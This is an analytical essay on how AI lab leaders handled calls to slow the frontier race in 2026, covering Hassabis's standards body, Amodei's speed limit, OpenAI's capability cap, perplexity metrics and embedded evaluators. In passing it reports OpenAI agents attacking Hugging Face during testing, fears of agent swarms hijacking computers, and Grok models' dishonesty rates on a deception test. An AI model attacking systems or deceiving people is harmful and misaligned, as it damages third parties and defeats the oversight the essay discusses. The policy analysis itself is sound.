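Six months later, Hassabis proposed a way to meet the condition. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he asked the United States to set up a standards body for the most capable models. His example was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers. The brokers pay for it, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it.

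Under the plan, the body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored above a threshold would count as "frontier", whether American or foreign, open or closed. Its developer would hand it over for testing up to 30 days before release. The testers would look for dangerous skills in cybersecurity and biology, and for signs of the model deceiving people or trying to get round its safeguards. They would update the tests perhaps every quarter. Submission would be voluntary at first, but once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the American market. If the danger became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the companies.

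Hassabis told Axios (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026) that independent members should form a majority of the body's board and that he hoped to have it running by the end of the year. He had spent months briefing the Trump administration, European officials and the heads of rival laboratories. The Next Web's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* reported that Altman called the plan "thoughtful" and that even Musk thought it a good starting point. Three days after Hassabis published the plan, news broke that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, said that Scott Bessent had helped develop that proposal and that the SEC would oversee the new body.

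Altman and Amodei had published their own plans in the preceding weeks. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* found that the three men agreed on outside testing and American leadership, and differed mainly on who should have final authority.

| Leader | Model for the regulator | Power over releases |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | The Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft | A federal agency could block a model from the first day |
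| Hassabis | FINRA | Voluntary reviews at first, which could later become a condition of entering the American market |
| Altman | The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites | An international forum would certify companies and countries, and use access to models and markets to make them comply |

Although Hassabis didn't spell this out, his plan might ease the antitrust problem that Felstead raised, because American courts have tolerated some restrictions on competition when a regulator supervises them. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court protected the exchange's fixed commissions from an antitrust suit because the SEC had authority over them. A slowdown ordered by a federally supervised body would probably be legally safer than one that Pichai and Altman arranged between themselves.

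The slowdown is also the vaguest part of the plan. Hassabis wrote that the body could coordinate a slowdown "if deemed necessary", but he didn't say who would decide, what evidence they would need or whether a company could refuse. The tests take place just before release, when a developer may already have been using the model internally for months. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during testing, so a check just before release would have come too late.

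Critics also worry about regulatory capture, in which rules end up serving the firms they are meant to restrain. Google can easily wait a month for certification, but a start-up that has just reached the frontier may not be able to. Hassabis would exempt models below the threshold, but this protects small companies only until they become serious competitors. Industry funding is another weakness, though FINRA's worst known failure looks more like incompetence. A review FINRA commissioned in 2009 found that its examiners had missed repeated warnings about Allen Stanford's multibillion-dollar fraud.

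### Promises that Google changed

In 2018, after thousands of employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, Google published a list of AI uses it would not pursue. The list included weapons, and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Google deleted the list in February 2025.

Hassabis shares the blame for this with his employer, because he and James Manyika, a Google executive, co-signed the post that accompanied the change. They argued that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. He may well have believed this, since war had returned to Europe and other AI companies were already working with the military. But DeepMind itself had set the condition in 2014 that its technology be kept away from the military. In April 2026 Google made a deal that let the Pentagon use its technology, and several employees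 said publicly that they had resigned over it, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026).

Google's weapons pledge was specific and had stood for seven years when the company dropped it, citing competition. That makes it useful evidence about Google's promises, although the pledge had nothing to do with how fast Google develops AI.

Google has also been late with safety information. In 2023 it promised the White House that it would publish reports on all its significant new models. It opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 without one, published a thin report about three weeks later, and followed it with a fuller one. Google had described the March release as experimental, which is a weak excuse because a dangerous model can do the same harm whatever its label. In August, sixty British parliamentarians signed a letter from the campaign group PauseAI accusing Google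 DeepMind of breaking promises it made at the Seoul summit.

Google's safety framework contains a condition much like the one Hassabis accepted at Davos. In the February 2025 version, Google said its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. This clause was looser than OpenAI's equivalent because it could apply even if no rival had done anything dangerous, and it didn't require Google to announce the change.

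### The model that never came

Google's longest delay of 2026, which was longer than any of OpenAI's or Anthropic's, was caused by poor performance rather than restraint. In May, Pichai said that Gemini 3.5 Pro, the next flagship model, would arrive in June, but it did not. Business Today's *Google’s Gemini 3.5 Pro delayed; Performance falls short of expectations* (2026), drawing on a Bloomberg report, attributed the delay to the model's poor coding. Google added more programming examples to the training data in late June, but the model improved less than Google wanted, so the company went back to redo the training. Alphabet's shares fell about 4% on 16 July.

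Google told Axios on 21 July that Gemini 3.5 Pro was still in testing (*Google releases series of new cheaper Gemini models*, 2026). By August, the research firm SemiAnalysis thought Google might have shelved the model, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *消息称谷歌已搁置发布Gemini 3.5 Pro AI模型* (2026). The same report said Google had fallen to eighth among AI laboratories on one widely used index. While customers waited for the larger model, Google released four smaller, cheaper ones in 106 days, according to Shao's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026).

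Then Google caught up quickly. It released four Gemini 4 models in about seven weeks, beginning with Argon on 1 October, according to the Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*. Neon, the fourth, replaced Argon and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which suggests that 3.5 Pro never reached general release. According to Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*, Neon ranked third overall on the index where the company had been eighth among laboratories in August, and first on a related index of coding agents. Mowshowitz found in late November that early users were also enthusiastic.

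Google therefore made most of its recovery in the same autumn that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding work back. It probably didn't plan to take advantage of them, because Gemini 4 was already well under way in August. But in those months Google announced nothing comparable to OpenAI's eleven-day pause or Anthropic's six-week postponement. Its closest step was limiting who could use certain models. It initially offered Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber only to governments and selected partners, and planned to give a cybersecurity version of Neon to trusted defenders. Such limits make misuse less likely, but they don't slow the development of the next model.

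Bonk reported that Google has also agreed to invest up to $40 billion in its rival Anthropic, and that $30 billion of it depends on Anthropic meeting performance targets. The stake should make Google mind losing to Anthropic a little less, which lowers the risk in Armstrong and colleagues' model. But if the targets reward growth, the investment also gives Anthropic another reason not to slow down.

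### Is Hassabis a stabilising leader?

People who deal with Hassabis tend to trust him more than they trust his rivals. *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, advises governments not to give the heads of AI companies any influence over policy. If a government must consult one, Yudkowsky and Soares recommend Hassabis as the "least bad option", because he is the only head of a leading laboratory they have seen consistently keep his word. They have low confidence in this advice and mean it only as a comparison, but they have no reason to flatter him, since they think all the companies are risking human extinction.

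Hassabis's behaviour fits their description in some respects. He accepted less money in 2014, fought for years to limit his employer's power over his work, and asked for regulation that could bind Google. When Amodei called for pacing in September, Hassabis wrote that "the direction is correct", as Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reported.

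Fear of Hassabis helped to start the race. Emails made public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI show how strong that fear was. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that if somebody was going to build advanced AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. In 2016 Musk complained that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and said its philosophy was one mind ruling the world. In 2017 Sutskever and Brockman reminded Musk that he was worried Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", and said they were worried too.

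There is little evidence that Hassabis wanted any such thing, and some of the fear was about Larry Page, then the head of Google, who Musk thought was careless about the danger. But in a race the fear does harm whether or not it is justified. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, OpenAI's founders had high enmity towards DeepMind, and they responded by adding another team to the race. A leader's good intentions do little to stabilise a race if his rivals don't believe in them, or if they expect somebody else to control what he builds.

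By 2026 Hassabis's rivals seemed to fear him much less and praised his plan, perhaps because they had come to know him better or because Google was behind. The second explanation is less reassuring, because Google is no longer behind.

### What he can still decide

Hassabis gave up the daily running of Google DeepMind in August 2026. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis told staff that Hassabis would still advise his successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, on models and research. They did not mention any power to delay a training run or stop a release. NDTV reported that, according to a Google spokesperson, Hassabis would have few direct reports. He also planned to spend more time on Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company.

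Pichai wrote in the same message that Google had to "accelerate all this work". Kavukcuoglu's views on slowing down are much less well known than Hassabis's. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) noted that Google had recently lost one of Gemini's leaders to OpenAI and John Jumper, a Nobel laureate like Hassabis, to Anthropic. A new head who must stop the departures and catch up with competitors is poorly placed to propose a pause, even if he privately wants one.

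The change may have made Hassabis more useful outside Google, because he now has more time to persuade governments to create the standards body he wants. If that body could order a slowdown, it would do far more to restrain the AI race than he could by delaying a single Gemini model, but whether it gets that power depends on the US government.

Hassabis's promises and Google's have different weaknesses on the four tests. Google's weapons pledge was specific. The condition Hassabis accepted at Davos is clear but nearly impossible to meet, and he has not said what would trigger his proposed slowdown. His clearest sacrifice was the money he turned down in 2014. The standards body would require little sacrifice from Google unless it ordered a slowdown.

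Google has already failed the third test, whether restraint survives when a rival pulls ahead. It released a chatbot soon after OpenAI did, and when it fell behind again in the summer of 2026, Pichai told staff to speed up. As for enforcement, California's SB 53 requires Google, like Anthropic, to follow a published safety framework, but Google writes the framework itself. No outsider can hold Google to what Hassabis said at Davos, and he no longer runs the laboratory that would have to pause.

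## xAI and Meta under Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg

Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg each hold most of the votes in their companies, so they need nobody's agreement to pause their laboratories, whereas Hassabis would have needed Sundar Pichai's. A founder with this control can easily begin restraint without persuading a board, but he can also easily abandon it because nobody inside the company can hold him to what he said.

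### How much control they have

Musk founded xAI, which builds the Grok models, in 2023 and merged it with X (formerly Twitter) in 2025. SpaceX acquired the combined company in February 2026, but SpaceX's outside shareholders have very little say. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) reported that Musk held 85.1% of the votes in May, and he was expected to keep about 83.6% after the June share offering, according to SpaceX's *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026). Pension funds complained in a letter, reported by Fortune (2026), that only holders of a special class of shares can remove him, and he owns more than 90% of that class.

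Zuckerberg had 60.8% of Meta's votes in April 2026, according to Meta's *Definitive Proxy Statement* (2026). The next month, a proposal to change the share structure that gives him this majority failed with 26.5% of the shareholder vote, as corpgov reported in *Meta AGM Results*. If Zuckerberg voted against it, as his board recommended, at least two-thirds of the other votes must have been in favour.

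Shareholders can't dismiss Zuckerberg, and he has spent heavily on projects that investors disliked. Meta attributed 18% of its 2025 costs, or about $21 billion, to Reality Labs, the loss-making division that develops its headsets and smart glasses. A founder who can do that could also afford a long delay for safety. But investors can still put pressure on him by selling, since a low share price makes it harder to pay engineers in shares. Meta's shares lost almost two-thirds of their value in 2022, and that November he cut 11,000 jobs.

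Musk's control of xAI let him drop one commitment almost unnoticed. He had registered the company in Nevada as a benefit corporation, a legal form similar to Anthropic's. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had given up this status by May 2024, when Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its public purpose. xAI did not announce the change, whereas OpenAI had to negotiate its restructuring with state officials.

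### Musk's calls for a slowdown

Musk helped found OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, gave it roughly $38 million and left its board in 2018 after failing to take control of it. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a charity he had helped fund, published an open letter asking every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories wouldn't stop. Musk, who had registered xAI on 9 March, signed the letter. When he announced the company that July, he said he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that a pause wasn't realistic. xAI released its first Grok model in November.

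A six-month pause in 2023 would hardly have affected xAI, because it had no model yet. OpenAI had the most to lose. This doesn't prove that Musk signed for tactical reasons. He had been warning about AI since 2014, before he had an AI company, and in August 2024 he supported SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down. OpenAI opposed the bill, and the governor vetoed it. Musk's support is the best evidence that he is sincere, since the law would almost certainly have applied to xAI.

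In February 2025 Musk put the chance of human "annihilation" at 20%, as Pillay (2025) reported in *The 'Oppenheimer Moment' That Looms Over Today's AI Leaders*. That is the middle of the range attributed to Amodei, who runs his company very differently. Leaders can evidently draw different conclusions from the same estimate of the danger.

Musk's conclusions have also changed. In August 2026 he argued that his company needed to build powerful AI before others did, but Landymore (2026) couldn't make sense of his reason in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*. In September he endorsed Amodei's call to slow down, according to Wheatley (2026) in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*.

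A general slowdown would again have suited xAI. In November the head of SpaceX's AI division, Mike Nicolls, told staff that the company was falling behind Anthropic, according to International Business Times UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'* (2026), which drew on a *New York Times* report. Musk doesn't appear to have slowed the development of his own models. SpaceX dropped its AI companions project in September and broke up the 60-person team behind its image generator in November, but it also moved engineers from another project to work on Grok's core abilities, which suggests it was trying to catch up. When a Democratic congresswoman called that month for a pause on advanced AI, Musk replied only that it was "a Brave New World", according to Rediff's *Brave new world* (2026).

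Musk did make one concrete proposal. International Business Times' *AI's Biggest Companies Are Calling For A Slowdown* (2026) reported that he wanted the big American companies and the leading Chinese developers to examine one another's models before release. The idea is attractive because rivals would look hard for faults, but they would also be tempted to exaggerate what they found. OpenAI and Anthropic did a limited version of this in 2025, when they tested each other's public models and published the results. Tests before release wouldn't slow down training, though, so the proposal falls well short of the pacing that Musk had just endorsed.

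### xAI's late safety documents

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, xAI promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. It published a draft on the day the Paris summit opened. The draft covered only future models, and xAI said it would finish a revised version within three months. The watchdog group the Midas Project pointed out that xAI missed that deadline. xAI published the final framework in August 2025.

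The final version sets numerical limits, which few companies' frameworks do. One condition for releasing a model is a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a test of whether a model under pressure will contradict the beliefs it otherwise states. In November 2025 xAI reported a rate of 49% for one version of Grok 4.1, up from 43% for Grok 4, and released it. xAI kept its promise, but the limit was so loose that keeping it required very little.

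xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a safety report. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised this publicly, and xAI published a short report about six weeks later. The day before the launch, the Grok account on X had praised Hitler. xAI deleted posts and launched the new model on schedule, though Musk could have postponed it with a single message. Amodei, who does have a board to answer to, had held back Claude 3.7 Sonnet over a private warning.

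xAI released Grok 3 in February and Grok 4.1 in November. It was producing a major model every four or five months, but it took fifteen months to write its framework.

### Renting computers to rivals

By late 2026, SpaceX was making more than half its money by renting computing power to Anthropic and Google, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026). In August, Musk temporarily renamed an internal group chat "Sell compute because we can't compete". Anthropic's payments should reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the agreed capacity, and Google's contract is worth as much as $920 million a month. Together, these payments would be more than two and a half times SpaceX's average monthly revenue in 2025.

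Renting out chips has held back some of Musk's own products. In October he called Grok Bot, an agent that carries out tasks for subscribers, the fastest-growing product he had ever seen. On 1 November, after SpaceX tightened Grok Bot's usage limits, he said it cost too much to run for the revenue it brought in, as Teslarati's *Grok Bot users hit with weekly limits early, Elon Musk explains* (2026) reported. SpaceX could earn more by renting the same chips to other laboratories. The rentals don't slow the race, because the chips then run Anthropic's and Google's models instead of Grok.

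Renting computing power to Anthropic also gives Musk a reason to dislike strict limits on AI that he didn't have in 2023. Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Names 2 Anthropic Favorites Ahead Of Its IPO* reported him saying that Anthropic would probably want another 10 gigawatts of computing power from SpaceX, about thirty times the capacity in their first deal, unless severe limits on AI left Anthropic unable to use it. An industry-wide slowdown might therefore help Grok catch up but cost SpaceX far more in lost rent.

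Musk also said that Anthropic would lose its contracts if he ever judged its conduct to be "really terrible for the world". In principle, a supplier with this power could punish a laboratory that broke a truce. But Musk alone would decide what counted as terrible, and ending the contracts would cost SpaceX about $37 billion a year.

### Zuckerberg and personal superintelligence

Zuckerberg worries less about losing control of AI than about a few people controlling it. In January 2025 he said the safest course was to make sure AI was "pretty equally distributed", according to Pillay. At the time he meant open release, or publishing a model's weights for anyone to download and modify. That July he described a new goal, "personal superintelligence", AI that helps individuals pursue their own aims, and wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. A year later he still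 presented wide access as the safeguard against control by a handful of companies and governments, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*.

Zuckerberg has been more consistent in warning that somebody could monopolise AI than in supporting open release as the remedy. Moving away from open release is cautious in one respect, because nobody can recall weights once they are public, although it also stops competitors from copying Meta's work. But a leader who mainly fears that somebody else will monopolise AI has a reason to hurry whenever a rival pulls ahead. He could also see a pact among the leading companies as the concentration of power he wants to prevent.

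On 15 September 2026, three days after Amodei's call, Zuckerberg wrote that the industry didn't need a coordinated slowdown. He argued that each laboratory already has good reasons to be careful, because users won't want agents that ignore their instructions and companies are liable for the harm they cause (Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*).

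This argument is reasonable for faults that customers notice, but much weaker for a disaster that mostly harms other people, because a court can't collect more than a company has. Meta's operating profit in 2025 was $83 billion, while a catastrophe could easily cost the world trillions.

Zuckerberg offered Meta's own conduct as evidence, saying the company had delayed its Muse model "for several months to focus on safety and security", without asking any rival to wait. If so, Meta held back a model for longer than OpenAI or Anthropic did in any of their announced pauses of 2026. But Mathur's account of the post doesn't give any dates or describe the problem Meta was fixing. Outsiders would need Meta's test results to rule out that it delayed Muse because of poor performance, which was the reason for Google's long delay.

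He also said that Meta had committed most of its computing power to products that serve people rather than to "racing towards recursive self-improvement", and that other companies could do the same. "Most" could mean as little as 51%, which would leave almost as much for capability research as the racing companies in Gan's model devote to it.

Meta made a firmer commitment in its 2025 safety framework. It said it would stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" certain catastrophes if it couldn't reduce the risk. The word "uniquely" weakens this commitment, because Meta wouldn't have to stop if a rival's model could already help someone cause the same catastrophe.

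### Is a leader who promises little easier to predict?

Zuckerberg is more predictable than Altman or Musk in one respect. Rivals know not to count on Meta joining a slowdown, so they won't hold back in the mistaken belief that it will follow. Musk argued for building powerful AI first and then, within weeks, for slowing down, which made his actions much harder for rivals to predict.

But a predictable leader may not stabilise the race. Rivals who expect Meta to act independently have more reason to race, even if Meta would stop for months after finding a serious fault.

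Keeping quiet about a delay also wastes some of its value, because rivals can't respond to a pause they don't know about. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that Zuckerberg revealed the delay in September, as an example of what Meta had already done. Meta would have helped more by announcing the delay when it began and explaining what would end it. That wouldn't have required Meta to promise anything about the next model.

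### What feuds and hiring raids cost

Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, described the laboratories as setting aside years of feuds in September to endorse a slower pace. Such feuds cause several kinds of harm, some of it to people outside the companies.

Musk sued OpenAI in February 2024, withdrew the case and sued again that August. In February 2025 he led a group that offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. Altman refused, and offered to buy Twitter for a tenth of that. While defending the lawsuit, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised its restructuring, saying it wanted to know whether Musk was funding them. One was Encode, which was campaigning for California's SB 53. The dispute between Musk and Altman had made work harder for people seeking rules that would bind them both. Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, said OpenAI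 had also demanded his private messages about the bill. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on its mission, said publicly that this didn't "seem great".

Lawsuits also make frank conversation risky. Musk's lawsuit made public the emails in which OpenAI's founders discussed their fear of Hassabis. An executive thinking of calling a rival about a pause has to consider that a court may order them to hand over their notes of the call.

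When AI companies recruit each other's staff, pausing work becomes riskier. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a data company, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new superintelligence laboratory. Zuckerberg then recruited several OpenAI researchers, and Altman said that Meta was offering signing bonuses of $100 million. OpenAI was about to give its tired staff a week off. *Wired* reported that one of OpenAI's leaders warned them that Meta would use the week to pressure them into deciding quickly on job offers while they were away from their colleagues.

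The episode suggests that engineers with nothing to do are easier to poach, though a week's holiday is a much smaller interruption than a pause in training. Companies that agreed to slow down might therefore want to agree not to recruit each other's staff. American antitrust law makes this very hard. In 2010 the Justice Department made Google, Apple and four other companies end such agreements, and four of the six later paid $415 million to settle a lawsuit by their employees.

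Financial interests can reduce hostility. Musk once attacked Anthropic as a threat to Western civilisation. In November 2026, when Anthropic was one of SpaceX's largest customers, he said its staff seemed like "good people", according to Asianet Newsable. He added that he had met many of them before he agreed to rent them computers, so getting to know them may also have softened his view.

### The four tests

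| Test | Musk | Zuckerberg |
|---|---|---|
| Was the promise specific? | The 2023 letter named a threshold and a length. His 2026 endorsement did neither | Meta's framework names a condition for stopping, but his computing pledge has no figure |
| Did keeping it cost anything? | Little or nothing. A pause would have fallen mainly on rivals | Several months of Muse's sales and use, by his own account |
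| Did he keep it when a rival pulled ahead? | No. He built a competitor to OpenAI within months of signing the letter | Perhaps. Meta was behind its main rivals when it delayed Muse |
| Could an outsider check or enforce it? | Hardly. SB 53 applies, but xAI writes its own framework | Hardly. SB 53 applies to Meta in the same way |

Zuckerberg does better on the third test than his rejection of a joint slowdown might suggest. OpenAI stopped work when it had just released its best model, whereas Meta had been trailing since its Llama 4 models disappointed in 2025. If safety really was the reason for the delay, Meta showed restraint when doing so risked putting it further behind.

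Courts and regulators have held both men to commitments on other matters. In April 2022 Musk signed a contract to buy Twitter for $44 billion, and in July he tried to withdraw. Twitter sued to force the purchase, and he completed it in October, a day before the judge's deadline. In 2019 Facebook, as Meta was then called, paid $5 billion to settle the Federal Trade Commission's charges that it had broken an earlier privacy agreement with the agency. The settlement also required Zuckerberg to certify every quarter that the company was complying, with civil and criminal penalties if he certified falsely.

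A government could ask for the same kind of personal certificate about a limit on training, and this would work even at a company whose founder can't be dismissed. The government would first need a limit clear enough to certify, and neither Musk nor Zuckerberg has agreed to one.

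## The rivals' joint calls to slow down in 2026

Between July and November 2026, people at competing AI companies publicly called three times for a slower race. Two rival leaders both promised to let outside experts work inside their companies, but neither set a speed of development for those experts to check.

### What the employees asked for

On 28 July, soon after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, employees of the frontier companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to back international work on the technology and rules needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". More than 1,200 people had signed by the next day, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

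The signatories didn't ask anyone to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted the option of slowing down later, with support from a third party.

The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, several of Anthropic's founders, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Amodei was the only head of a frontier company among the first twenty names displayed. Everyone signed as an individual, so the statement did not bind any company.

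John Schulman, who had left Anthropic to become chief scientist at the start-up Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helped establish common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something and knows the others know it. A public list of worried scientists at each company might slightly reduce the mutual doubt that drives the race in Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, though most signatories don't decide how fast their employers develop AI.

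Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, commented that no one was willing to stop unilaterally. Within weeks, OpenAI briefly paused some of its training.

### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September Amodei called for the industry to slow down. He thought this had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control, but that researchers could learn a great deal from the models of 2026. He argued that if companies spent an extra year or two on alignment before AI reached critical levels of capability, they could greatly reduce the risk. He also worried that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

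He proposed three steps, which companies and governments needn't take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company admits embedded evaluators, who check that it follows its safety practices and report incidents. Banking regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in much the same way.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law gets in the way.
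3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

ABC News reported that Amodei ranked possible international agreements by difficulty. He thought governments could most easily ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release would be harder to agree on, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still.

Of the three steps, Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators. That was a sensible place to begin, since a rival has little reason to believe a promise to slow down until someone can check it. But only the other two steps would slow anyone down, and both depend on people outside Anthropic.

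| Leader | What he said about slowing down | What he undertook to do |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, OpenAI | Agreed that the industry needs to pace the frontier | Admit evaluators with employee-like access |
| Musk, xAI | "Dario is right", but research itself is unlikely to slow | Nothing specific |
| Hassabis, Google DeepMind | The direction is correct | Nothing specific |
| Zuckerberg, Meta | The industry doesn't need a coordinated slowdown | Nothing jointly with rivals |

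Altman picked the part of the plan he could match without giving up any of his lead. He also said OpenAI needn't wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. According to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, neither his reply nor Musk's fully endorsed the plan.

Musk added that companies could choose to keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. This qualification changes the proposal a good deal. Withholding capabilities would limit misuse by customers but do little about Amodei's main fears, since companies would still use the models to build their successors, and one of the models in the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

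Holding back releases could even make a truce harder to police, because rivals learn what a company has built mainly when it goes on sale. Anthropic's pause on general releases has this drawback unless someone inside the company can report on its progress.

### A speed limit and a height limit

On 30 November Amodei moved from asking companies to slow down to outlining a law that would make them. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* and Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* summarise his five principles:

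- **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess the risks of an advanced model before training it or using it internally.
- **Testing and auditing.** Public agencies or licensed third parties would test models and could block their training or deployment.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Companies would have to give them employee-like access.
- **A speed limit.** A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor.
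- **Pacing.** Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing further.

Companies already do some of the first two. Mowshowitz supports both, but he doubts that a legislator could specify a risk report that xAI or Meta could not easily game if they wanted to. He asks Amodei who would decide whether a report or a test result was good enough.

The speed limit is the most original part. To see how it would work, suppose a company's rate of progress is proportional to the capability of the model its researchers use, and capability would double every D₀ months if they always used the newest one. If they have to wait w months before using each new model, the one they use is weaker than the newest by a factor of 2^(w/D), where D is the new doubling time. Progress slows by the same factor, so D = D₀ × 2^(w/D).

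If capability would otherwise double every four months, a 60-day wait stretches the doubling time to about 5.2 months and a 90-day wait to 5.7. Anthropic's own 14-day wait stretches it only to 4.3 months, though Amodei said the company might lengthen the wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. But if AI sped up research until capability doubled every month, a 60-day wait would stretch the doubling time to two months, halving the rate of progress. The rule therefore slows a company most in the runaway case Amodei fears. The example overstates the effect for now, because people still do much of the research.

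A company might avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps, so that no model is "much more capable" than the one before. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra only 75 days apart. A regulator could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that went through the full wait.

Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted to limit how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and to raise that limit as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. They argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. Companies would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. At the first threshold, they would have to show that people could still monitor what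 their models were doing.

Amodei wants to limit how quickly models improve, while Altman and Brockman want to limit how capable they become. The two proposals could work together. Slowing the pace gives safety researchers time, but a company can still reach any level of capability if it waits long enough. A cap on capability could prevent that, if people could agree on where to set it.

The companies differ more over who should decide. As Diario TI points out, Amodei relies on the law while OpenAI relies on an agreement among laboratories. Altman had welcomed a federal framework in September, but he gave governments no particular role in his November essay. He and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it or what would happen if they didn't. In a post that NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* reproduced,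 Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

In these texts, Anthropic also promises to stop if it decides that AI can't be built safely, and OpenAI promises to stop if superintelligence would make people lose control. Each company alone judges whether its condition is met.

Neither man said whether he would accept an indefinite pause if every relevant company and country joined it. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to answer this, because Amodei's objection about authoritarian states wouldn't apply to such a pause. Hassabis had already answered a similar question at Davos.

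### Can perplexity measure the frontier?

To measure whether a model has reached a capability threshold, OpenAI suggested using perplexity alongside other tests. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1, while a model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/4 would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing each time among four equally likely tokens.

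The measure is attractive because it improves fairly smoothly as companies train larger models, whereas scores on many other tests soon reach their maximum. But Pachocki, who proposed the idea on 22 November, conceded that it is hard to compare between laboratories, according to Diario TI.

One reason is that companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose Alder's and Birch's models both give a word a probability of 1/16. If Alder treats the word as a single token, its perplexity is 16. If Birch splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/4, its perplexity is 4. Birch's model looks much better, although the two predict the word equally well.

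Researchers can correct for this by measuring performance per character. They would also need to test every model on the same text and make sure no company had trained on it. OpenAI's published figures come from its own internal code, so outsiders can't check them.

Pachocki also admitted that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, a problem that is harder to fix. A company that had reached an agreed limit could keep making its models more capable through better reasoning or tools while their perplexity barely changed. If companies added other tests to catch this, they would have to agree on how much each test counted, and each company would have a reason to favour tests on which its own models scored poorly.

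Publishing the figures was still useful. OpenAI gave rivals commercially sensitive information without asking for theirs first, and Amodei welcomed the measure as a step towards a common one. An evaluator working inside several companies could run the same test on all their models, including unreleased ones.

### What happened to the embedded evaluators

OpenAI had tried a small version of the idea before Amodei proposed it. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI for three weeks in the summer. The companies' later arrangements gave outsiders more time and more freedom to publish.

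| Arrangement | People | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July to August | One from each | Internal code, documents and some technical staff, with an escort on site | A broad summary. OpenAI could redact it, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose the redactions |
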